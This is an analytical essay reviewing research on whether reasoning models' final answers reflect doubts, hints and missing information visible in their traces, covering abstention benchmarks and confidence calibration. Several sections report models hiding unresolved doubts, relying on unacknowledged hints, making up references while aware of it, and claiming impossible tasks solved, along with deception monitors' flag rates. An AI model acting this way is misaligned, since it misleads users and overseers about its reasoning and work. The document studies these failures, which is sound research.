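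Hints and doubts are different, so an answer can "suppress" the acknowledgment of a hint, as Young puts it, without hiding any doubt. A hint is a reason for choosing an answer, while doubt concerns whether the answer is right. A model that writes "the key has B, so it's B" relies entirely on a hint and expresses no doubt. A model can also write "B or C, I'll guess B" when nobody has given it a hint. An answer that openly credits the professor's hint may still be completely unhedged.

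An answer can reasonably leave out a doubt that further checking resolved. But an answer that leaves out a hint always omits something relevant, because checking can't change the fact that the hint led the model to its answer. We therefore can't use the drop from 87.5% to 28.6% to estimate how much doubt disappears.

The format of the answers matters too. The instructions asked for exactly one option, and the models with the largest gaps most often answered with a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a hint or express doubt. This probably explains much of the variation between models. None of gpt-oss-120b's answers mentioned a hint, although 93.0% of its traces did, whereas 79.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers mentioned one. The keyword search is also imprecise, because its list includes ordinary words like "source" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands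 of words of trace than in a short answer.

### When the doubt was clearly still open

In some of Young's examples, the trace does contain an unresolved doubt or even favours a different answer. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. The hint pointed to C. The model noted the conflict, chose C and gave only that letter as its answer. The trace never resolved the conflict, so the defence fails here. The user couldn't have known that the model's reasoning favoured A.

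On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a reason to prefer option B, but the model chose D, the wrong option, because of the hint. Its answer left out this conflict and gave a reason for D that hadn't appeared in the trace: people with diabetes produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. Young selected these examples from cases in which a misleading hint had worked, so they show that such things happen but not how often they happen on ordinary questions.

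OpenAI has looked for similar cases without planting hints. Its system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes using GPT-4o to check for deception in o1-preview's traces and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts (OpenAI, 2024). GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses. In 43 cases, or 0.04%, the model had made something up and the trace contained evidence that it was aware of this. This happened mainly when a user asked for references that the model couldn't look up, and a made-up reference in the answer looks just like a real one.

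The 0.04% is a share of all responses, including those whose traces expressed no doubt. In the invented case, 40 of 100 responses had an open doubt to report and 30 of them left it out, which is 30% of all responses but 75% of those with a doubt to report. If most of OpenAI's prompts were easy requests, the overall rate could be very low even if the rate among difficult ones was high.

In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI suggests this might happen because, during reinforcement learning, a fallible grader can give a confident answer a high reward even when the reasoning expresses uncertainty. Training can therefore teach a model to sound more certain than its trace. This is a plausible explanation for lost doubt, but OpenAI doesn't test it separately in the card.

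In conversations chosen to resemble real use, a monitor flagged as deceptive about 4.8% of responses by o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 2.1% of those by a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The flag rates cover every kind of deception, including false claims to have finished a task, so the rates for dropped doubt alone can be no higher.

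A monitor that reads the trace and the answer together can rule out the defence on ordinary questions better than the other designs can, because it can check whether a doubt is still open at the end of the trace and whether the answer mentions it. OpenAI asked its monitor about deception, which is narrower than leaving out a doubt. A model that fails to decide between 240 and 720 and then answers "240" has left out an open doubt without presenting anything it had reason to think was false.

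## What do models do when the trace notices that information is missing?

A final answer can fairly leave out a doubt that the model has settled. That reason doesn't apply to unanswerable questions, because checking can't supply a fact that the question leaves out. For example, in one GSM8K problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week, for a total of 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. If the problem didn't give the length of a sprint, a model could work out only that he runs nine times that length each week, and it would have to make up the 60 metres to answer "540".

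Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to give a definite answer to a question with missing information. The model can say that it doesn't know, ask for the missing number or, under broader definitions, add a caveat such as "540, if each sprint is 60 metres". An unqualified "540" is an error whatever the trace contains, so researchers can count these errors without first judging whether the doubts in the trace were resolved.

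### Suspecting a gap and answering anyway

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people filter out any that were still solvable. They then used GPT-4o to mark every step in the traces that expressed doubt about whether the problem could be solved.

| Model | Traces that expressed this doubt | Answers that abstained |
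|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1 | 100% | 16.0% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 32B | 83.3% | 24.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 typically pointed out the missing information in its second paragraph and then wrote about 50 more paragraphs. It used "maybe", "perhaps" and "might" 44.7 times per response, compared with 4.3 times when the problems were complete. Even when the question was just "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and gave the answer 2.

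Five ordinary chat models did much better on the altered GSM8K problems, abstaining on 44% to 55% in responses of about 100 to 220 tokens. But one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, did as well, abstaining on 56%.

The 95.5% figure probably overstates how often DeepSeek-R1 detected that information was missing. A single step expressing doubt was enough to count, and this model's traces express doubt often. The main analysis also reports the rate only for problems with missing information, so it doesn't show how often the same suspicion appears in traces for complete problems.

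### AbstentionBench

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), which ran 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern something nobody knows. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A small Llama model judged the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

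To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → distilled DeepSeek | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |

Both reasoning models answered more questions correctly and abstained far less. Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, which the paper writes as "24%". As in the earlier test, o1 did about as well as the chat models, with a recall of 0.66.

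How obvious the gap is seems to matter a lot. Kirichenko and colleagues altered GSM8K by deleting everything before the final question, which in James's case would leave only "How many total meters does he run a week?" On these questions o1 abstained about 95% of the time, compared with 56% when Fan and colleagues removed a single number. (The two groups also used different judges.)

The study's central observation is that traces often expressed uncertainty while the answers remained definite. One question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but doesn't give the ladder's length or any other speed. In its trace, s1.1 writes that the length is missing. It then tries 5 metres because that is common in such problems, tries other lengths, writes that it is going in circles, and starts working backwards from the answer options. Its final answer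 is "6*sqrt(2) B", with no mention of the missing length.

The test's format may partly explain this. The researchers cut off traces after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, began the answer with "Final Answer:", which encourages the model to give a result. The ladder question also offers four options, none of which is "not enough information". A student in an exam would pick one too, but a user who gets "B" from a model can't tell that it is a guess.

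Counting doubt in the trace as abstention would be only a partial fix. Traces also contain doubts about questions the model can answer, so a rule that turned every doubt into "I don't know" would withhold good answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the trace as well as the answer, recall rose but precision fell, particularly for s1.1.

### Longer traces and earlier training

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help models abstain. The researchers capped s1.1's traces at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer traces, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable maths problems. The distilled DeepSeek model's abstention also got worse on science and maths exam questions. o1's recall on science questions was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it barely changed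 on the two sets of maths questions.

The researchers looked at where in training models gain or lose the ability to abstain. They tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. The table gives average recall across all the datasets.

| Version | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.43 | 0.57 |
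| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Kirichenko and colleagues point to the fall in the last row and suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches models to commit to an answer. This is plausible, since a model can't earn the usual reward for correctness on a question that has no answer. But the fall is only one or two points, and for questions with missing context, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model learned from example answers. The researchers suggest that few of those examples had anything missing.

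The two reasoning models that lost 20 and 28 points also learned from examples, specifically DeepSeek-R1's traces. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Its responses to GSM8K problems became much longer, and it abstained less when a number was missing. These studies therefore support imitation as a cause at least as well as they support the reward.

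### Separating detection from abstention

A model that answers "540" may have overlooked the missing length, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (May 2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two failures separately. One judgment by a language model covers the trace: does it explicitly recognise that something is missing or ambiguous? Another covers the answer: does it abstain? The share of detected gaps that lead to abstention is then

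abstention at detection = (detected and abstained) / detected

The questions came from Fan and colleagues' collection and from the mathematics, history, science and medical parts of *AbstentionBench*. The researchers tested two open models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Gap detected | Abstained | Detected but still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, before | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% |
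| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, after | 77.8% | 63.6% | 14.2% |
| Distilled DeepSeek 14B, before | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek 14B, after | 64.7% | 52.7% | 12.0% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. This calculation assumes that every abstention followed a detection, which was true of all 200 abstentions that five people checked.

Before training, both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where their traces detected missing information. In the rest, a reader of the trace would have known that the question was defective, but a reader of the answer alone would have been misled. The most common problem, though, was that the model didn't detect the gap at all. Qwen3 missed it in 47% of questions and the DeepSeek model in 55%. Reporting every detected gap in the final answer would therefore have fixed fewer than half of their mistaken answers.

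The figures after training need two qualifications. The paper gives Qwen3's detection rate as 77.8% in the text but 69.4% in its main table, and with the lower figure only 5.8% of gaps were detected but still answered. The researchers also call this "plain" reinforcement learning, although it used questions with missing information and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. The remaining gap is therefore what survived training aimed at the problem, and the usual training for correct answers may well leave a larger one. (Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, almost closes it.)

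### Did the model know?

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models recognise the flaw internally but fail to act on it. They gave five open models unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures, the model made up an answer. In others, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens, so it gave no definite answer that could mislead the user.

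The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts, either at each "wait" or at each paragraph break, and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model could abstain when interrupted. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the model often explained it correctly. The researchers also trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. For most models, the probes' accuracy exceeded 80% by the end of the trace.

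These results show that information about the flaw was available, but "knowingly" is too strong. Asking the model why a question is unanswerable tells it that the question is unanswerable, so a good explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw when told there is one. A probe can also pick up information that the model itself doesn't use. The researchers found that in failed attempts, the model chose "I don't know" at fewer of the interruptions than in successful ones, and gave it a lower probability. The model seems to have considered abstaining without settling on it, which is weaker than knowing that the question was unanswerable.

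### How early the gap comes up

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues looked at when the trace first mentions missing information. They tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K problems with one value removed and on questions from *AbstentionBench*. A language model checked each sentence of the trace for a statement that something was missing.

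On average, the first such sentence appeared within about the first quarter of the trace. The four small models that the researchers later trained wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, so in a trace of that length, more than 900 tokens would follow. This fits the earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 raised the problem in its second paragraph.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 25%. The prompt told the models that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they noticed this, so we would expect them to raise the subject early. The judge also had a balanced accuracy of only 87% on sentences that a researcher had labelled. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary sentence in ten, it would flag an average of one of the first ten sentences in any trace, even if the model had noticed nothing.

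Some of the reasoning after the first mention of the missing information is useful. A solver who can't find the length of a sprint should reread the problem, in case the length follows from something else. But rereading takes a few sentences, not three-quarters of the trace.

The researchers also gave 24 questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. The participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and recognised both kinds well above chance. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the people did. The comparison favours the people, because they had seen an example of each kind of question and chose between buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write their own responses.

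### Does thinking always make abstention worse?

Comparing a reasoning model with the chat model it came from can't separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of writing a trace. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can, and some recent models let users do this. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 such models on the same questions in both modes. When the models had no access to documents, thinking lowered their rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points.

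Many of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise. Asked when a company opened its Oslo office, a model might abstain with thinking off but say with thinking on that the company has no such office. Over 3,404 matched questions, thinking changed 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. A denial at least warns the user that something is wrong with the question, but it may be a false claim where the model would otherwise have honestly said "I don't know".

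When the models could use retrieved documents, the effect of thinking depended on the model family. Thinking raised correct abstention by 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven models.

Results on video questions are similarly mixed. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests models on videos of simulated scenes, such as a ball falling through pegs, and hides the outcome behind a wall or stops the video too soon. It also asks questions that the video can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items with thinking and 34% without. A large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 29% in its thinking version and 38% in its ordinary version.

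The researchers also checked about 100 failures per model for doubt in the traces. Doubt appeared in 24% of the failures from the thinking version of Qwen3-VL, the highest rate of any model, even though thinking had made it less likely to abstain. In most of its other failures, the model described things that weren't in the video, so the trace contained no warning for the answer to leave out.

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) covers more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working through coding tools. According to its full title, models can notice that such a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

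### When "Unknown" is one of the options

Models can also answer "Unknown" when no information is missing. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic puzzles in which every conclusion was definitely true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The extra option made little difference on ordinary four-option questions.

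When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer from the premises and would pick "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of these puzzles. They used another language model to identify the conclusion each trace supported. In 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", its trace had reached the right conclusion.

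But the same check assigned the wrong conclusion to another 37.4% of these traces. The extra option therefore held back almost as many wrong conclusions as right ones, and holding back a wrong one helps the user. The check was also unreliable, because it got about a third of the traces wrong even without the extra option.

When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, the models got about 66% of these puzzles right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correction for guessing that Althoubi used implies that the models knew the answer to about (0.66 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 32% of them. For the rest, "Unknown" may have been a fair report of the model's uncertainty, even though the puzzle had an answer.

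An abstention doesn't prove that the model was unsure. A test made up only of unanswerable questions can't show whether it was, because a model that answered "Unknown" to everything would get a perfect score.

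## Is a model's confidence at the end of its reasoning accurate?

If a user asks for a percentage, a model can answer "240, 60% confident" rather than just "240" or "I don't know". This percentage is the most direct way to tell a reader about doubt in the trace, if it is accurate. Reasoning models seem to give more accurate percentages than ordinary chat models, but they still tend to be overconfident, particularly on questions they often get wrong.

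To measure accuracy of this kind, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. They then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or calibration error for short. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 65% confidence to 40 answers, of which 24 (60%) are right. The differences are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is

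0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

### Better than chat models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to work out an answer, assess its confidence and pick one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

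The table shows three of the pairs on the two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → distilled DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 → distilled DeepSeek, NonambigQA | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
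| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep, NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' better calibration here, because they were usually no more accurate and sometimes less so. Accuracy can affect calibration because a model that always sounds sure looks less overconfident when it is right more often. Qwen2.5 gave one of the two highest confidence levels to more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. The distilled DeepSeek model spread its answers over more levels, but it rarely reported confidence below 55%.

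The count of 33 is less certain than the general pattern because the published results for two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. One model's results were probably copied by mistake. This doesn't affect the models in the table above. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues also found in *Thinking Out Loud* that fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning can improve the calibration of stated confidence.

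### Overconfident all the same

A month later, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong.

Calibration varied with the questions. On ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU, the models were right more than 90% of the time, so high confidence was mostly justified. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, every model scored below 40% and was poorly calibrated.

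If a model gave 90% confidence on every question, its calibration error would depend entirely on how hard the questions were. The error would be 5 points where its accuracy was 95%, and 50 points where its accuracy was 40%. Gemini came close to this, with a correlation of −1 between its accuracy and its calibration error across the five sets. For Claude, the best calibrated of the four models overall, the correlation was −0.69, so its confidence responded more to difficulty.

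### How much of the conflict is real?

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than chat models, while Mei and colleagues tested no chat models and asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated. A model can be better calibrated than its predecessor and still be badly overconfident. On NonambigQA, the distilled DeepSeek model had a much lower calibration error than Qwen2.5, but its error was still 0.195 and it was right only 49% of the time. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 69%.

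Measured calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. Yoon and colleagues had models choose from ten labelled levels, while Mei and colleagues asked for a bare number. When Yoon and colleagues tried asking for a bare number, the distilled DeepSeek model's calibration error on NonambigQA rose to 0.380. Since 47.7% of its answers were right, that implies an average confidence of about 86%, very close to what Mei and colleagues found. With bare numbers, the reasoning model's calibration error on these questions was higher than the chat model's in three of the four pairs.

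All four reasoning models still had the higher AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.15. A stated confidence of 90% on its own is therefore more useful for deciding which of a reasoning model's answers to check first than as the probability that an answer is correct.

The groups seem to disagree about how further reasoning affects calibration. Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily towards the end of the trace, while the chat models' calibration showed no consistent trend and sometimes got worse. Mei and colleagues ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Compared with low effort, high effort raised accuracy on GPQA by 10.8 points and reduced the calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely rose and the calibration error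 increased.

Both could be right if the first part of a trace improves calibration and later parts add little or make it worse. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to make the model continue after it had finished didn't reliably improve calibration further. But neither group tested both methods on the same models and questions.

Mei and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. Going from low to high effort raised it by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so both models became more confident in wrong answers, though Claude only slightly. To know whether this makes the models' confidence less useful, we would also need the change on questions they got right every time. If confidence rose by 15 points on those,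 wrong answers would be easier to tell from right ones than before.

The study's abstract goes further, saying that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but averaged over all the questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the specific figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Where the number comes from

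A model's stated confidence could come from an internal estimate of its own knowledge or from the text it has just written. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on 270 questions. When the model answered without a long trace, its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Forcing it to write a long trace first raised the AUROC to 0.80, and more reasoning raised it to 0.88.

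This happened even with simple factual questions, which don't seem to need step-by-step reasoning. One explanation is that the trace works like repeated sampling. If a model is unsure which of three reformers founded an institution, ten separate runs will produce a mixture of names, and one long trace will probably mention several of them too. The model can then base its confidence on how many serious candidates came up and how easily it dismissed them, which it can't do without the trace.

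Podolak and Verma then gave the trace alone to a second model and asked it for a confidence score. The second model's scores separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the original model's (AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.851). Much of the information behind the original model's confidence must therefore be in the trace, where anyone who can read it could use it.

The reader and the original model did equally well overall, but their confidence in individual answers often differed, with a correlation of only 0.57. The result therefore doesn't show that the model simply bases its confidence on the written trace. The reader may also have been able to answer some of the questions without using the reasoning, since a trace usually restates the question. Even after long traces, the model gave its wrong answers an average confidence of about 80%. Like the models that Yoon and colleagues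 asked for bare numbers, it had learned to rank its answers but not to lower its confidence enough for the doubtful ones.

In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model's confidence changed with the text of its reasoning. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, the distilled DeepSeek model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point where they interrupted its reasoning. Its confidence rose when the trace stated that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it mentioned Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

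They also edited the traces to find out which parts mattered for calibration. Keeping only the steps that led directly to the final answer, without the alternatives and the backtracking, raised the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as having no trace (0.150). Removing the passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence raised the error only to 0.063. Backtracking and considering alternatives seem to improve calibration more than explicitly assessing confidence does.

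Having a model review the trace can also reduce overconfidence, but not for every model. Mei and colleagues gave each trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When instructed to look for flaws, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

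### Can particular phrases shift it?

If a model's confidence depends on the text of its trace, rewording the trace might change that confidence even when the content stays the same. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from traces while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible. With the rewritten traces, the distilled DeepSeek model answered almost the same share of questions correctly but became overconfident, and its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.262 on NonambigQA.

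The phrases therefore affected confidence, at least in this model. But the rewriting also changed what the traces claimed. In one trace, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the model writes that it is pretty sure the order is Danish but not completely certain. The edited version states as fact that the order is Danish, and higher confidence is a reasonable response to a trace full of such statements.

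The AUROC on TriviaQA unexpectedly rose from 0.782 to 0.837 after the edit. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and most of the answers at 65% were wrong. Words of doubt therefore seem to have lowered the model's confidence overall without helping it distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for influential phrases on a larger scale, using nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured internal confidence, which is the probability of the chosen option after the words "So, the answer is", rather than the confidence a model states. They then fitted a regression to predict this probability from the phrases in the trace.

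Counterintuitively, for the distilled DeepSeek model based on Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were linked to higher confidence, and "double check" and "make sure" to lower confidence. The topic of the question may partly explain this. The phrases linked to low confidence also include "subtract" and, for another model, "calculate" and "total number", which are common in mathematics problems, while many of the other questions tested reading comprehension.

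To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five most strongly linked to high confidence. Qwen3's calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.166. But when they told it to use those phrases instead, the error also fell, to 0.167. If the phrases were responsible, the two instructions should have had opposite effects, so the improvement probably came from something else about the changed prompt.

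For the distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, avoiding the phrases cut the calibration error from 0.245 to 0.079, the largest improvement among the reasoning models. It also cut accuracy from 62% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. Ozaki and colleagues say their method works without a drop in performance, which is clearly wrong for this model. Of the two studies, the rewriting experiment is better evidence that wording affects confidence, because it did not change accuracy.

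### Why confidence can rise on a wrong answer

Confidence taken from token probabilities has a further problem, which follows from how language models work. The seating puzzle, whose right answer is 720, shows how it arises. (The probabilities here are invented.)

1. Before writing a trace, the model gives 240 a probability of 0.4 and 720 a probability of 0.35.
2. The trace tries the faulty method and concludes "so there are 240 ways".
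3. The model now has to predict an answer that follows this sentence. Almost any text that continues sensibly from it will say 240, so the probability of 240 rises to 0.9.
4. The trace repeats 240 in a summary, and the probability rises to 0.99.

The last two steps don't depend on 240 being right. If the trace had reached 720 instead, they would have changed the probability of 720 in the same way. The first probability is P(240 | question), and the last is P(240 | question, trace), which mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the trace.

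In *The Cost of Reasoning* (March 2026), Welch, Konuk and Smith call this implicit answer conditioning and present evidence for it from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives the scores for 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures.

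| Measure of confidence | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, told to reason | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Model's own judgment that the answer is right | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement between ten attempts | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose from about 64% to 80% across the columns, but the probability of the answer stopped indicating which answers were right. Agreement between attempts became much more useful for this. The model generates a new trace for each attempt, so if it is uncertain whether the answer is 240 or 720, it will answer 240 in some attempts and 720 in others, even if it gives its answer a probability near 1 at the end of each.

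To check the explanation, the researchers took 3,900 traces that already contained the final answer, masked every mention of it, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. When the 8-billion-parameter chat model was told to reason, masking raised its ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, nearly as high as with no trace at all (0.498). Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference.

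This is strong evidence that repeating the answer distorts its probability, at least on these open questions about everyday images. The test is harder to interpret on MathVista, where masking random tokens did a lot of damage by itself, probably because it removed parts of the calculation.

The harm probably comes from pushing all the probabilities close to 1, since raising them all by the same amount wouldn't change their ranking. If right answers start at around 0.8 and wrong ones at around 0.5, they are easy to tell apart. Once they reach 0.99 and 0.98, small differences in wording can rank a wrong answer above a right one. This may be why a higher answer probability was a bad sign in Althoubi's reasoning models.

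The mechanism explains answer probabilities much better than it explains stated confidence. Welch and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was right and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. This measure did not rise systematically, and it had almost no connection with the number of times the answer appeared in the trace. A model writes a stated percentage with the whole trace in context, so a firm conclusion may raise that percentage too, but these results suggest the effect is weaker.

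*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that committing to an answer early and using the rest of the trace to justify it strongly predicted flawed reasoning. High confidence at the end of a trace could therefore be a weaker sign of sound reasoning if the model was confident from the start than if it became confident after comparing alternatives.

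### Overconfidence as the reasoning budget grows

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) develops a similar idea into a theory about longer reasoning. It supposes that a model picks an answer at the beginning and that every later step depends on that choice. Each step that agrees with the answer makes the text more consistent, and the model reports more confidence, but its accuracy can't change because its answer stays the same. Past a certain amount of reasoning, the model should therefore become increasingly overconfident.

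Researchers tested this in June 2026 on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it gains 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slip. Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, answered under four instructions that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in the table is the sum of the reported accuracy and overconfidence.

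| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence was halved. This contradicts the claim in the study's subtitle that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". The model's confidence was near the maximum on every question from the start, and reasoning made it somewhat more justified. The only sign of drift is the rise between the second and third rows, which is weak evidence because there were so few questions.

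The researchers rely mainly on a different measure, the calibration error, which they report as 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, and then 0.050 and 0.015 with more. These figures can't be right if they cover the same answers as the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The calibration error can never be smaller than that gap, so a gap of 0.493 means an error of at least 0.493. It can be larger, because overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel out underconfidence in another when the overall gap is calculated.

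Hiremath and Hiremath also counted only the 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) that had both an answer and a usable confidence number. Phrases like "moderately confident" didn't qualify. An unsure model may be more likely to state its confidence in words, so the method probably dropped some of the least confident responses. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this problem and note that real models can change their first answer. They had also planned to test a larger model but ran it only without reasoning.

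A different kind of task provides better support for the idea. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets consistently made their calibration worse. A model can't work out by reasoning how much climate scientists agree. It has to recall something relevant, and further reasoning may only produce more arguments for its first guess.

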